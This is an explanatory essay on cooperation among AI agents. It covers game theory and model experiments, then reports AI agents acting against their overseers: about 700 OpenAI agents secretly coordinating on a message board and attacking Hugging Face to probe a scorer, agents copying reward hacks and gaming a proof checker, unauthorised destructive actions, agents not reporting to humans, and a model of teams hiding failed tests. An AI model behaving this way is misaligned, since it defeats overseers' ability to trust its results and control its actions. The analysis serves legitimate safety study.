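Models can also cooperate when it does no good. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave each of six players 40 units and let them contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group's total fell short of 120, there was a known probability that a catastrophe would destroy everything the players had kept. In the original prompt, players were given no individual goal but were told that the group "must" reach the target.

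Four of the five models contributed between 18 and 37 units even when the probability of catastrophe was zero and contributing helped nobody. The researchers then removed the moral wording and told players that only their own cash payoff mattered. With zero risk, Claude Haiku 4.5's contribution fell to 0.3 units and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's to 1.4, while Grok 4.20 still contributed 37.

At a 10% risk, Claude and Gemini still contributed about 20 units each under the selfish instruction. That left them with 20 each, whereas members of a group in which nobody contributed would have kept 36 each on average. Strong risk aversion could explain this, but it can't explain contributions at zero risk. A model that contributes its equal share may therefore just have a habit of splitting targets equally, and might keep doing so when the group needs something else.

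### Meeting again

An agent that defects in the compute dilemma gets 4 instead of 3. If the two agents will probably share a budget again tomorrow, its partner can punish it then. The harshest punishment is permanent retaliation, which game theorists call grim trigger. An agent using this strategy cooperates until the other agent defects once, then defects forever.

Let δ be the chance that another round follows the current one. Against a partner that uses permanent retaliation, an agent expects these totals:

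- from always cooperating: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)
- from defecting now and in every later round: 4 + δ + δ² + … = 4 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 4(1 − δ) + δ, or

δ ≥ (4 − 3)/(4 − 1) = 1/3.

This is a weak requirement, since a game with δ = 1/3 lasts only 1.5 rounds on average. If the lone defector's payoff rises from 4 to 8, δ must be at least 5/7, which means an average of at least 3.5 rounds.

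The lone cooperator's payoff of −3 does not appear in the condition, because each agent expects the other to start by cooperating. The payoff matters when an agent doubts that its partner will do so. Suppose δ is 0.8 and an agent thinks its partner will either use permanent retaliation or always defect. The agent should start by cooperating only if it thinks the probability of permanent retaliation is at least 4/11. Two agents that always defect are also in equilibrium, however likely they are to meet again.

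The argument depends on the agents not knowing which round is the last. If both know that it is round ten, neither can be punished later for defecting in that round, so both defect. Since both will defect in round ten, neither can deter defection in round nine by threatening to retaliate, and the same reasoning rules out cooperation in every earlier round.

Real models only partly follow this logic. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, while Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. In Zarov and colleagues' public goods game without punishment, the share of runs in which no agent contributed in the final round rose from 23% at training step 100 to 71% from step 150 onwards.

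One member that stops contributing in the last round can make a whole group miss its target. In Huynh and colleagues' games, five copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and one of Qwen3-235B reached the target only 11 times out of 30, while all-Gemini groups always reached it. Qwen tended to contribute its share for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth.

### Mistakes and strangers

Permanent retaliation also copes badly with mistakes. Suppose both agents read a usage log that correctly records every real defection but has a 5% chance in each round of showing one that never happened. If ε is this error rate, the condition for cooperation becomes

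δ(1 − ε) ≥ 1/3.

Errors in the log barely weaken the incentive to cooperate, but they greatly reduce what the agents gain from it. With δ = 0.99, the game lasts 100 rounds on average, and two cooperators with a perfect log each expect a total payoff of 300. With 5% errors, a false entry typically starts permanent retaliation within about 20 rounds, so each agent expects only 134, compared with 100 if both had defected from the start.

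Milder retaliation works much better. If both agents defect for one round after an apparent defection and then cooperate again, a real defector gains 1 immediately and loses 2 in the next round, if there is one. Without errors, this deters defection whenever δ is at least 1/2. In the example with δ = 0.99 and 5% errors, each agent's expected payoff is about 291.

Retaliation also requires knowing whom to retaliate against. Suppose agents change partners every round and defect only against partners they know to be defectors. If *r* is the chance that a new partner knows, an agent that always defects gets 4 in the first round and an average of 4 − 3*r* in each later one. Cooperating is at least as good only if

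δ × *r* ≥ 1/3.

With δ = 0.8, at least five in twelve partners must know about a defection to deter it. If none of them know, an agent gains by defecting even if the agents are certain to play again.

When group members are anonymous and see only the number of cooperators, as in Willis and colleagues' games, they can punish a defector only by withdrawing cooperation from everyone. This makes defection hard to deter in large groups. In a group of 64 whose members each defect by mistake 1% of the time, 47% of rounds contain at least one defection. Members who retaliate every time will soon stop cooperating, but ignoring defections removes the deterrent.

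#### Testing repetition and reputation

Tewolde and colleagues tested these ideas with the same six models, still telling each to maximise its own points. After each round there was an 80% chance of another, and players saw what had happened in the last three rounds. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3. With these payoffs, the threat of permanent retaliation needs only a 50% chance of another round to sustain cooperation.

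Playing repeatedly with the same partners raised the average score across the four games from 7 to 59. When players met new partners every round and saw each partner's record, the score was 32. It fell to 23 when they also saw the records of the partner's earlier partners.

In theory the fuller record should help, because it can show whether a player defected to exploit a cooperator or to punish a defector. It can also reveal which players always cooperate and leave punishment to others. The models may have handled the longer histories badly. In games with changing partners, they even cooperated less with players who had cooperated in the previous round than with players who had no record yet.

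The researchers also varied the chance of another round between 70% and 90%. This made little difference to cooperation with fixed partners, which is compatible with the theory because all these values are above 1/2. With changing partners, cooperation increased as another round became less likely, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

An earlier test of reputation used the donor game, in which one agent gives up resources so that another receives twice as much. Agents then change partners, so giving benefits the giver only if later partners learn of it. In 2024, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes ran the game over several generations, keeping the highest-scoring agents each time. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with the highest average scores, followed by groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. Developers have since replaced all three models, and Affonso's results suggest that such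 rankings may not carry over to their successors.

### Paying to punish

A fine can target one defector without ending cooperation for everyone else, but someone has to impose it. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, agents chose each round between a group with sanctions and a group without them. Members of the sanctioning group received 20 extra tokens, which they could keep or spend. Each token spent either took 3 tokens from another member or gave another member 1.

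Suppose all seven agents are in the sanctioning group, and six contribute everything while one contributes nothing. The free rider keeps its 20 tokens and loses only the 4.6 it would have got back by contributing them, so it is 15.4 tokens better off. Six punishment tokens would take 18 tokens from it and make free riding unprofitable. If the free rider then contributes in every later round, each of the others gains 4.6 tokens per round.

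A member that pays for all six punishment tokens gets its money back within two rounds. But the five others benefit equally without paying, so each member would rather leave the punishing to someone else (the second-order free-rider problem). Near the end of the game, too few rounds remain to recover the cost. Bodies rely on immune cells for policing, but a group of identical agents has no such specialists unless someone assigns the role.

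Human players in the original experiment punished 1.66 times as often as they rewarded, while every language model in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' study rewarded more often than it punished. Rewards move tokens between members, so a group does not become poorer when everyone contributes and rewards. But rewards have a similar weakness to punishment, because an agent can accept them without giving any.

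Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether the threat of punishment works on language models. It kept contributions high among Zarov and colleagues' agents, but in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), adding a punishment stage slightly lowered contributions at every model size tested. The correlation between punishment received in one round and punishment dealt in the next was close to zero, so punished agents did not noticeably retaliate. Zarov and colleagues had trained their model in organisations, which may have made it more responsive to teammates, but neither experiment tested this.

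#### Rules without an enforcer

A group could agree in advance that its members must punish defectors. *Internal vs. External* (2026) compares rules that language-model agents wrote for themselves with rules found by an outside optimisation process. In one public goods game, the optimiser produced the rule that each agent should spend a token to punish any other agent it sees contribute less than 10.

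In another run of the game, the agents deliberated and required each member to contribute at least 1% of its wealth, with automatic deductions for anyone who fell short. The simulation had no way to make those deductions, so the agents read the rule and decided for themselves whether to comply. The paper concludes that self-governing groups are reluctant to penalize their own members.

An outside program could do the punishing instead. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) adapts a design in which one program monitors a market for signs of misconduct and another raises the penalties step by step. This solves the second-order problem because no member has to sacrifice anything to punish another, but someone must still build the programs and keep members from tampering with them.

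#### Starting with a warning

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how communities manage shared resources such as pastures and irrigation water without destroying them. One of the principles she drew from successful cases was graduated sanctions, which are small for a first offence and increase with further ones. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026) expresses this as

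*S* = *f*(number of past defections),

where *S* is the size of the sanction and *f* increases with the number of defections. The first sanction mostly serves as a warning, so an honest mistake does not end cooperation as it would under permanent retaliation.

The company might warn an agent the first time it uses too much compute, halve its allowance for a day after the second offence and suspend it after the third. An agent could then gain from defecting once, but not from defecting repeatedly. The company would also have to let old offences expire. Otherwise, with a 5% chance of a false log entry each round, an honest agent would average five false entries in 100 rounds and would very likely be suspended.

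*Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes a similar series of escalating penalties for AI agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, from warnings to limits on how often an agent may act to bans. It notes that penalties may not deter an agent that keeps no memory between sessions. They can still limit the damage, since an agent restricted to one edit an hour cannot do much harm in a day. They also alert the agent's operators that it needs fixing.

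Ostrom's other principles include monitoring and giving members a say in the rules. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) offers one explanation of how costly sanctioning can persist. People may adopt it because those around them do, and other groups may then copy successful ones. But in the large groups that Willis and colleagues studied, copying high earners spread selfish instructions. Imitation seems likely to help only when cooperators already earn more than defectors, for instance because sanctions reduce what defectors earn.

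### Agreements that change the payoffs

A contract can remove the temptation to defect before anyone acts on it. Suppose A and B agree that whoever defects pays the other an amount *t*. If both defect, the payments cancel. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

| A | B | No contract | *t* = 2 | *t* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | cooperates | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| cooperates | defects | −3, 4 | −1, 2 | 2, −1 |
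| defects | cooperates | 4, −3 | 2, −1 | −1, 2 |
| defects | defects | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

With *t* = 2, defecting against a cooperator yields 2 instead of 3, so neither agent wants to leave mutual cooperation. They could still remain in mutual defection, because an agent that cooperates alone gets −1. With *t* = 5, cooperating is better whatever the other agent does. In general, *t* must exceed 1 to remove the temptation to defect against a cooperator, and must exceed 4 to stop mutual defection from being an equilibrium. The contract only moves value between the agents, so it requires no outside money.

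This works even if neither agent cares about the other or the team. But someone must check whether an agent defected and enforce the penalty. The defector has a reason to deny what it did, and with *t* = 5 its partner has a reason to accuse it falsely. A reliable usage log can settle a dispute about computing time, but it can't show whether the documentation agent tried hard or whether extra compute for the database was good for the whole program.

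An agreement must also bind both sides. Tewolde and colleagues cite a result by Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie that unilateral promises of payment will not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Later designs therefore require every player to accept a contract before it takes effect.

A mediator achieves something similar without payments. A and B can each delegate their decision to the mediator, a program with a published rule. It cooperates for both if both delegate, and if only one does, it defects on that agent's behalf. An agent that delegates gets 3 if the other also delegates, and otherwise gets what it would have got by defecting. Delegating therefore never leaves an agent worse off than choosing for itself, provided the program follows its rule.

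#### How well the devices worked

Tewolde and colleagues had the models design their own contracts and mediators. Each player proposed one, and all players voted for the proposals they approved of. Players could still refuse to sign the winning contract or to delegate to the winning mediator. The researchers also simulated what would happen if users gradually switched to the models that earned the most. In the table, 0 again means that everyone defects and 100 that everyone cooperates.

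| Device | Equal mix of six models | After switching to higher earners |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 2 |
| Repeated play, same partners | 59 | 99 |
| New partners, with their records | 32 | – |
| New partners, with fuller records | 23 | – |
| Mediator | 70 | 100 |
| Contract | 80 | 100 |

Contracts and mediators worked best in the original mix of models, but repetition became almost as good after selection. Selection pushed out the few cooperators when there was no device, as in Willis and colleagues' large groups, whereas cooperative models earned more and spread when there was one. The exact ranking is uncertain, because the researchers ran each combination of players only three times and repetition's results varied widely between games.

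Contracts did not always divide the gains equally. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 114, more than it would have received if everyone had cooperated without payments, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice in these games. A contract can therefore produce nearly all the cooperation a group needs and still leave one member with much less than another.

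The tests also left out the hardest part of a contract, which is detecting defection and enforcing payment. The game software had access to every player's move and changed the payoffs automatically, so no one could hide a defection or refuse to pay. A contract for the company's testing agent might be much less effective if nobody could tell a careful test from a quick one.

### When defectors simply move on

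Members can stop working with a defector instead of fining it. The three loyal members in the earlier effort example did better without their disloyal teammate, and Huynh and colleagues' Gemini agents would have done better without Qwen. Whether the threat of exclusion deters an agent depends on what it could find elsewhere.

Suppose an agent defects every round, loses its partner each time, and always finds a new one by the next round who knows nothing about its past. It gets 4 every round, while a loyal agent gets 3, so exclusion does not reduce its payoff. Now suppose every newcomer must first spend a round on limited terms that yield only 1. An agent that keeps defecting and moving on alternates between 1 and 4. Its average of 2.5 is less than the 3 per round it would get by staying with a partner and cooperating.

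The probation period must be longer when defectors have more to gain. If a lone defector gets 8, a roaming defector still averages 3.3 with two probation rounds, but 2.75 with three. Honest newcomers also lose from longer probation, since they get 2 less in each probation round than full members do.

Software agents can escape sanctions especially easily, because an operator can restart a banned agent under a new name or run dozens of identities at once. *Deliberative Curation* therefore limits newcomers' influence. Attaching an agent's record to the company that operates it might also help, because a company is harder to replace than a username. But someone outside the group would probably have to verify who operates which agent.

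Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let agents choose between a group with sanctions and one without, which is the closest these experiments come to free choice of partners. Agents running o1-mini chose the group without sanctions 72% of the time, and one explained that contributing nothing there would maximise its payoff. Llama-3.3-70B, which contributed the most, chose the sanctioning group almost every time. A group that introduces fines may therefore mostly attract agents that would have contributed anyway, and defectors will pay the fines only if they have no better group to join.

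### Who has to enforce

Without outside help, a group can use repeated interaction to encourage cooperation if its members keep meeting, can recognise one another and can see what each has done. Its members can also refuse to work with a defector. But a defector can escape both retaliation and exclusion by changing its identity, so agents that come and go freely will need someone to keep track of who they are.

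In principle, members can also punish one another, but the tests so far give little reason to expect language models to do so reliably unless someone assigns them the task or writes the rule for them. Leaving punishment to an outside program avoids the second-order problem but gives whoever controls the program power over the group.

Contracts and mediators depend most on an enforcer, who must observe the relevant actions and be able to move payments or carry out decisions even if a member no longer agrees. Agents that can read each other's code could write some of these commitments into their own programs, but they would still need to trust the computer that runs those programs.

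The company already controls its agents' compute, so it could automatically deduct any overuse from an agent's next allowance. This could make cooperation over compute stable in the game-theoretic sense even if the agents did not share an objective. It would do little to secure cooperation on work whose quality the company can't measure. None of these experiments shows whether an agent that has learned to cooperate under a contract would keep cooperating after the contract ended.

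## When agents serve their group and not their overseers

Fines and contracts can make the company's four agents keep to their shares of the compute. But agents that cooperate well can also cooperate against their overseers, the people responsible for them. Suppose the evening score falls with every test the program fails, and is 12 when the agents test honestly. The agents then agree that the testing agent will leave out the tests the program would fail. The score rises to 16, and customers later find bugs that do 10 points' worth of damage to the company. Each agent receives the whole score as its reward, so all four gain. None of them overuses compute or slacks off. An agent that told the company would bring every agent's reward, including its own, back down to 12.

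If the agents care only about their scores, the arrangement is stable in the game-theoretic sense, because no member gains by leaving it. A group can therefore be cohesive, meaning that its members hold firmly to a common aim, without being loyal to its overseers. Loyal agents can also lack cohesion if they doubt one another.

Payoffs can stand for any goal, so an agent that reports the missing tests because it cares about the company is defecting from its group. It gets more of what it wants and leaves the group worse off. Its motives are very different from a free rider's, but a fine on anyone who departs from the group's plan would deter both.

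### Twelve hundred agents with a common problem

The clearest real case is the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate began using a shared message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Around 95% of the attackers ran on one internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

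Each agent was told to solve its own task from ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems, in one permitted way. Nobody gave the agents a shared objective, but many came to share the aim of getting the automated scorer to pass tasks that flaws in the benchmark had made impossible. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

The agents were trying to get past a check that they had read about but that OpenAI had never built into its version of the scorer. OpenAI says the attack did nothing to improve their scores. Because members' incentives depend on what they believe, the false belief that the check existed held the group together about as well as a true belief would have.

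#### What the agents stood to gain

Self-interest explains much of the agents' cooperation. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so most agents in the group were stuck. A general way to pass impossible tasks would have helped all of them, since one agent's pass took nothing from another. Sharing a discovery therefore had little downside and might bring help in return.

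METR picked 100 of the attackers that joined in the busiest hour and had AI agents sort the reasons these attackers gave in their reasoning into seven categories. An attacker could give several reasons, and the table shows six of the categories.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
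| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

Self-interest could partly explain even the agents' willingness to risk their own tasks to get information for the others. An agent that cared about the group's total might give up a real chance of passing, which a selfish agent would not do. But a selfish agent with almost no chance of passing would have little reason to refuse, so volunteering in that position reveals little about an agent's motives.

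The group's recruiters looked for volunteers with little computing budget left. One agent urged another to keep its promise, arguing that the other already faced disqualification and so had no score to lose. An agent with a very large remaining budget also agreed to end its run early, but only after reasoning that its prospects might already be close to nil. The agent that had first proposed one type of risky experiment cancelled its own shortly before submitting, because it judged that the danger to its task outweighed the likely benefit.

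#### Helping the collective

Some of what the agents did is harder to explain by private stakes. Several set up experiments that would produce results only after their own runs had ended, and noted in their reasoning that the results would help other agents but not themselves. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget. Explicit trades were rare, and METR noticed no free riding, although an agent could easily have worked on its own task while others looked for a general solution.

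New arrivals often looked for work that needed doing and took it on without thinking much about whether it would help their own task. This resembles team reasoning, which one agent facing a risky experiment expressed as "We should obey collective."

The agents may also have seen each other as extensions of themselves, since nearly all of them ran on the same model. Hao and Ho's experiments suggest that some models would see their copies this way. But the agents on the board were both copies and teammates, so we can't tell from their behaviour which of the two mattered.

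A separate experiment gives some support to the idea that models favour their own group. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that language models conformed more to peers who shared their label, even a meaningless one such as "Blue" or "Green", and that the increase was largest when the peers were fellow AIs. The paper suggests that multi-agent training could strengthen this tendency by rewarding collaboration. However, its model did not discount the views of a human majority, so an agent that favours other AIs does not necessarily disregard people.

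Another possible motive is obedience, if multi-agent training had taught the agents to follow any instructions they found. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated because its next step on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and carried on. The first agent may have been following an instruction without any attachment to the group.

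Many agents probably had more than one motive. One agent justified continuing with "task impossible, peers doing it", which combines a private stake with the influence of the group. Private stakes seem to best explain why the agents gathered and what they worked on. They explain less well how much some agents gave up, which seems likely to have come from some mixture of identification with the group and obedience.

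#### Conflicts and refusals

The group was far from perfectly cohesive. Some agents ignored requests to pause, and their activity blocked other agents' work. One agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and took silence as consent.

Some agents refused to take part. METR describes one that recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it, and OpenAI quotes others that called it unethical and withdrew. But more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined in.

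Ethical objections changed agents' tactics more often than they stopped an agent. One agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access, and another vetoed this as social engineering. Judging by its name, the agent that vetoed the email was the one whose discoveries had made it possible to get into Hugging Face.

METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six in which an agent considered telling a human, and none in which an agent did so. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it. A few raised their concerns on the message board instead, as though it were the proper authority. Zarov and colleagues' model also largely stopped reporting to people outside its group in two test scenarios, though it too kept noticing the problems it didn't report.

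METR's findings have important limits. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. That model had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators considered it often unreliable and too ready to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. They did not check the classification of motives in detail, and an agent's written reasoning may not show what actually caused its behaviour. OpenAI redacted some details, though METR says it marked any important omissions. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour.

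The incident is also little evidence of how long such a group can last. Early on 12 July, many of the runs, including those of all the main coordinators, ended at the same moment, probably because of something outside the agents' control. We therefore don't know whether the agents would have kept helping one another after some had passed, or after the search for a general solution had clearly failed.

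### Did the message board become an agent?

In CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"?* (2026), the AI safety researcher David Krueger compares a swarm of AI agents to a colony of bees, which may be "better viewed as having one single mind". Grinbaum (2026) argues more carefully about the July incident in *The Hermon Moment*, distinguishing the message board, a place to store text, from "the Board", a social entity that the agents created by using it.

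Grinbaum gives four reasons for treating the Board as a separate entity. Nobody set it up deliberately. It outlasted individual members, because agents passed on projects and conventions before their runs ended. It was a single group with distinct roles, such as coordinators, recruiters and owners of shared resources. Finally, agents treated what came from it as a reason to act. For example, when an agent that had promised to sacrifice its run tried to delay, another agent reminded it of the promise, and the first agent ended its reasoning by deciding to keep its word.

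Grinbaum calls this pattern self-transcendence. The agents created an order through many small exchanges, and that order then constrained them as if from outside. Grinbaum argues that this description doesn't treat a communication network as a person. In Grinbaum's comparison, queues and markets also consist only of what individuals do, yet still constrain them, and saying so doesn't require attributing consciousness to a queue.

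This is not enough to make the Board an agent, and Grinbaum does not claim that it met the philosophical conditions for group agency. Its membership kept changing, and it had no settled way of making decisions. No single leader made them either. The most prominent coordinator sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and only 9 of the 30 agents METR sampled at random had received work that traced back to it.

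The tests of group agency give mixed results. When a way into Hugging Face appeared, hundreds of agents left other projects to pursue it within hours, much as a single agent might switch plans. Someone who treated them as one agent with one goal could have predicted this fairly well, but not the ignored requests to pause, since a single agent has no need to ask itself to stop. The group also seems to fail Lewis-Martin's test, which requires the parts to keep one another going. Its projects survived the loss of individual agents, but every agent depended on computing time from OpenAI, and activity dropped sharply once many of the runs had ended.

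The Board could therefore strongly influence its members without being an agent that anyone could hold responsible. Grinbaum warns that press accounts of a "rogue AI collective" encourage readers to blame the collective and look less closely at the people who designed, deployed and supervised it. OpenAI acknowledges two facts that hold whatever kind of entity the Board was: one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board in late May, and the company had not applied its public products' safeguards to these evaluations.

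### How cheating spreads

Nobody can rerun the July incident with each agent alone to see how much the agents influenced one another. Vaid (2026) made that comparison on a simpler task in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. Their instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy particular tests, and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

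Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 with a shared record of the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Those teams might have differed in other ways, such as having problems that were easier to cheat on, so Vaid also planted cheats in the record. Planting one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. Luna's rate was already high without a planted cheat because these agents had been told, in one sentence, that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests. In another experiment, the same sentence led 30 of 68 agents to cheat when they had no teammates.

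#### Rejecting the cheat

Agents often copied a cheat even after it had been caught. A rejected cheat still shows them how to pass a test that no honest program can pass. When agents could read in the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, 68% still copied the cheat, down from 96%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat also cheated.

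Little of this looks like loyalty to a group. Cheating did not help an agent's teammates, and a chat message from the cheater recommending its method made no difference. Agents copied a cheat in 84 of 84 cases when the record attributed it to a teammate, and in 72 of 84 when it appeared as their own earlier attempt. A group can apparently drift away from its overseers' rules without a shared goal, if its members learn from one another what the system will accept.

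#### Networks and warnings

Vaid tested how far cheating could spread from one agent by building 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the previous work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents were always honest. The record did not show which submissions the system had accepted. In networks where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

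Warnings from honest agents held the cheating rate in the networks to 12% after three rounds. In smaller teams, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat if nobody objected, 12 of 80 after one warning and 2 of 80 after two. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record gave no verdict on the cheat, but 82% did if the system had already accepted it.

The habit carried over to new work within a single conversation. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Restarting agents may remove much of the habit, provided they can no longer see the cheat itself.

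Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and notes that Hu and colleagues found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than GPT-5.5 did. The rates may not apply to other kinds of work, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test.

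### A hundred provers and a flawed check

In September 2026, Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a case study in which they had not planted the objectors. Kumari (2026) reports in *Can AI agents police each other?* that 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematical problems. They could post to a public board, send private messages and read one another's accepted proofs. Their instructions were to submit only genuine proofs.

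The agents had solved 37 problems correctly when one of them found a way to get the automatic checker to accept a worthless proof. Accepted proofs went into a shared library, so other agents could learn the trick by reading them. Agents used it to claim the remaining 34 problems over about 27 minutes.

About 14 agents cheated, about 9 of them from early on and the other 5 after first obeying the rules. About 24 opposed the cheating, and the remaining 62 never learned of it. Objectors therefore outnumbered cheats, although all 100 agents ran on the same model.

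The objectors tested suspicious proofs, warned others, filed complaints and proposed better checks. One stopped working until someone restored the integrity of the system. None of this protected the remaining problems, because objectors could not remove a false proof, reopen a problem or penalise a cheat, and nobody monitored their complaints as they came in.

### Why the groups behaved differently

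In all three groups, some members did things the group had been instructed not to do. The groups differed in what counted as success and in what a member who objected could do about the others.

| | Hugging Face incident | Vaid's teams | DeepMind's provers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Solve the task in one permitted way | Do not write code to fit the tests; stop if the task is impossible | Submit only genuine proofs |
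| What counted as success | Passing one's own task | Code that passed the visible tests, including the faulty one | Being first with an accepted proof, which closed the problem to others |
| What objectors could do | Refuse, or argue on the board | Report the faulty test; in some experiments, planted agents warned the team | Warn others and file complaints |
| Outcome | Over 90% of 533 established board users joined the attack | 94% cheated after seeing an accepted cheat | About 14 cheated, 24 objected and 62 did not know |

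The members' own interests may explain part of the difference. On the message board, one agent's success did not reduce another's chances, so a trick that worked could help everyone. Among the provers, each false proof took a problem away from agents that were still working on it honestly. Some objectors wanted the cheats to lose their credit and the problems to be reopened, which would have helped the objectors and happened to match what the overseers wanted. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the same competition also pushed some honest agents into cheating before all the problems were gone.

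If competition does produce objectors, overseers face a tradeoff in using a fully shared reward. It removes members' reasons to exploit one another, but it also removes a reason to report one another. In the example of the missing tests, nobody on the team loses when the score goes up, so nobody has that reason to report the others.

Agents that object also need the power to change the outcome. Vaid's results suggest that the provers' warnings achieved so little because the checker had usually accepted the false proofs before anyone complained. Vaid proposes accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and giving honest agents a way to reverse an acceptance. Reversal alone would probably not be enough, since 68% of agents copied a cheat after an audit had overturned it.

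Paglieri and colleagues recommend graduated sanctions and rules that the agents help to choose. In a passage that The Indian Express quotes, they also argue that depriving agents of legitimate ways to communicate only encourages them to create unmonitored ones. The July incident fits that argument, since OpenAI had given those agents no approved channel. The provers had an open channel and still cheated, but those who objected could say so there, and overseers could have read the channel if they had been watching.

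### A boundary that leaves the overseers out

The missing tests show how drawing the self-boundary around a team can make its members less likely to report. Suppose an agent gives its own score a weight of 1, each teammate's score a weight of *t*, and the company's loss a weight of *w*. Telling the company lowers all four scores by 4 and saves the company 10, so the agent prefers to tell if

10*w* > 4 + 12*t*.

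An agent that ignores its teammates will report once *w* exceeds 0.4, while one that cares about each teammate as much as itself will report only if *w* exceeds 1.6. This greater loyalty to the team quadruples how much an agent must care about the company before it will report.

Counting the company as one more member with equal weight would not be enough. The four agents together gain 16 points, which outweighs the company's loss of 10. The imbalance grows with the number of agents, even though their extra points are only numbers in a training log and the bugs are real. An agent that adds up everyone's payoffs needs a way to discount rewards the group obtained by spoiling the measurement.

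To object, an agent must also expect that someone will act on what it says. Suppose the company acts on a report with probability *r*, and writing one lowers the agent's payoff by 1 whether or not the company acts. An agent that ignores its teammates then reports only if *r* × (10*w* − 4) is greater than 1. The company would have to act on more than one report in six if *w* = 1, and on more than half if *w* = 0.6. An agent that cares about its overseers may therefore stay silent if they rarely read its reports, and its silence will look the same as disloyalty.

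A harmful group can also be stable in the other senses. OpenAI found that severe forms of unauthorised communication between agents became more common during one training run that contributed to the model behind the incident. Selection could have a similar effect. If the company kept the teams with the highest evening scores, it would keep the team that left out the tests and drop a team with an honest objector.

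An agent that defects from a harmful group may be doing what its overseers would want, but not every way of opposing the group is acceptable. According to OpenAI, some agents took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. They may have prevented harm, but they also made irreversible changes that nobody had authorised. If an agent is wrong to object, it does much less damage by refusing to help or raising an alarm than by deleting something. This is a reason to give agents a dependable way to pause work and call a human, and to be more cautious about letting them punish one another.

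OpenAI's planned remedies address some possible causes of the incident better than others. It intends to reward agents for recognising a broken task and stopping, which would reduce the individual incentive that led many of them to use the board. It is also training models to distrust unauthorised instructions, which addresses obedience to other agents. Neither change would necessarily affect an agent that helps its peers because it identifies with them.

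Some of this behaviour may be correctable without retraining. When OpenAI ran similar tests with the instructions and software of its public ChatGPT product, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. This does not show whether the agents had come to see their overseers as part of the group or were only following a clearer rule. The difference would matter on a task where the rule did not clearly apply and the other agents had already agreed on what to do.
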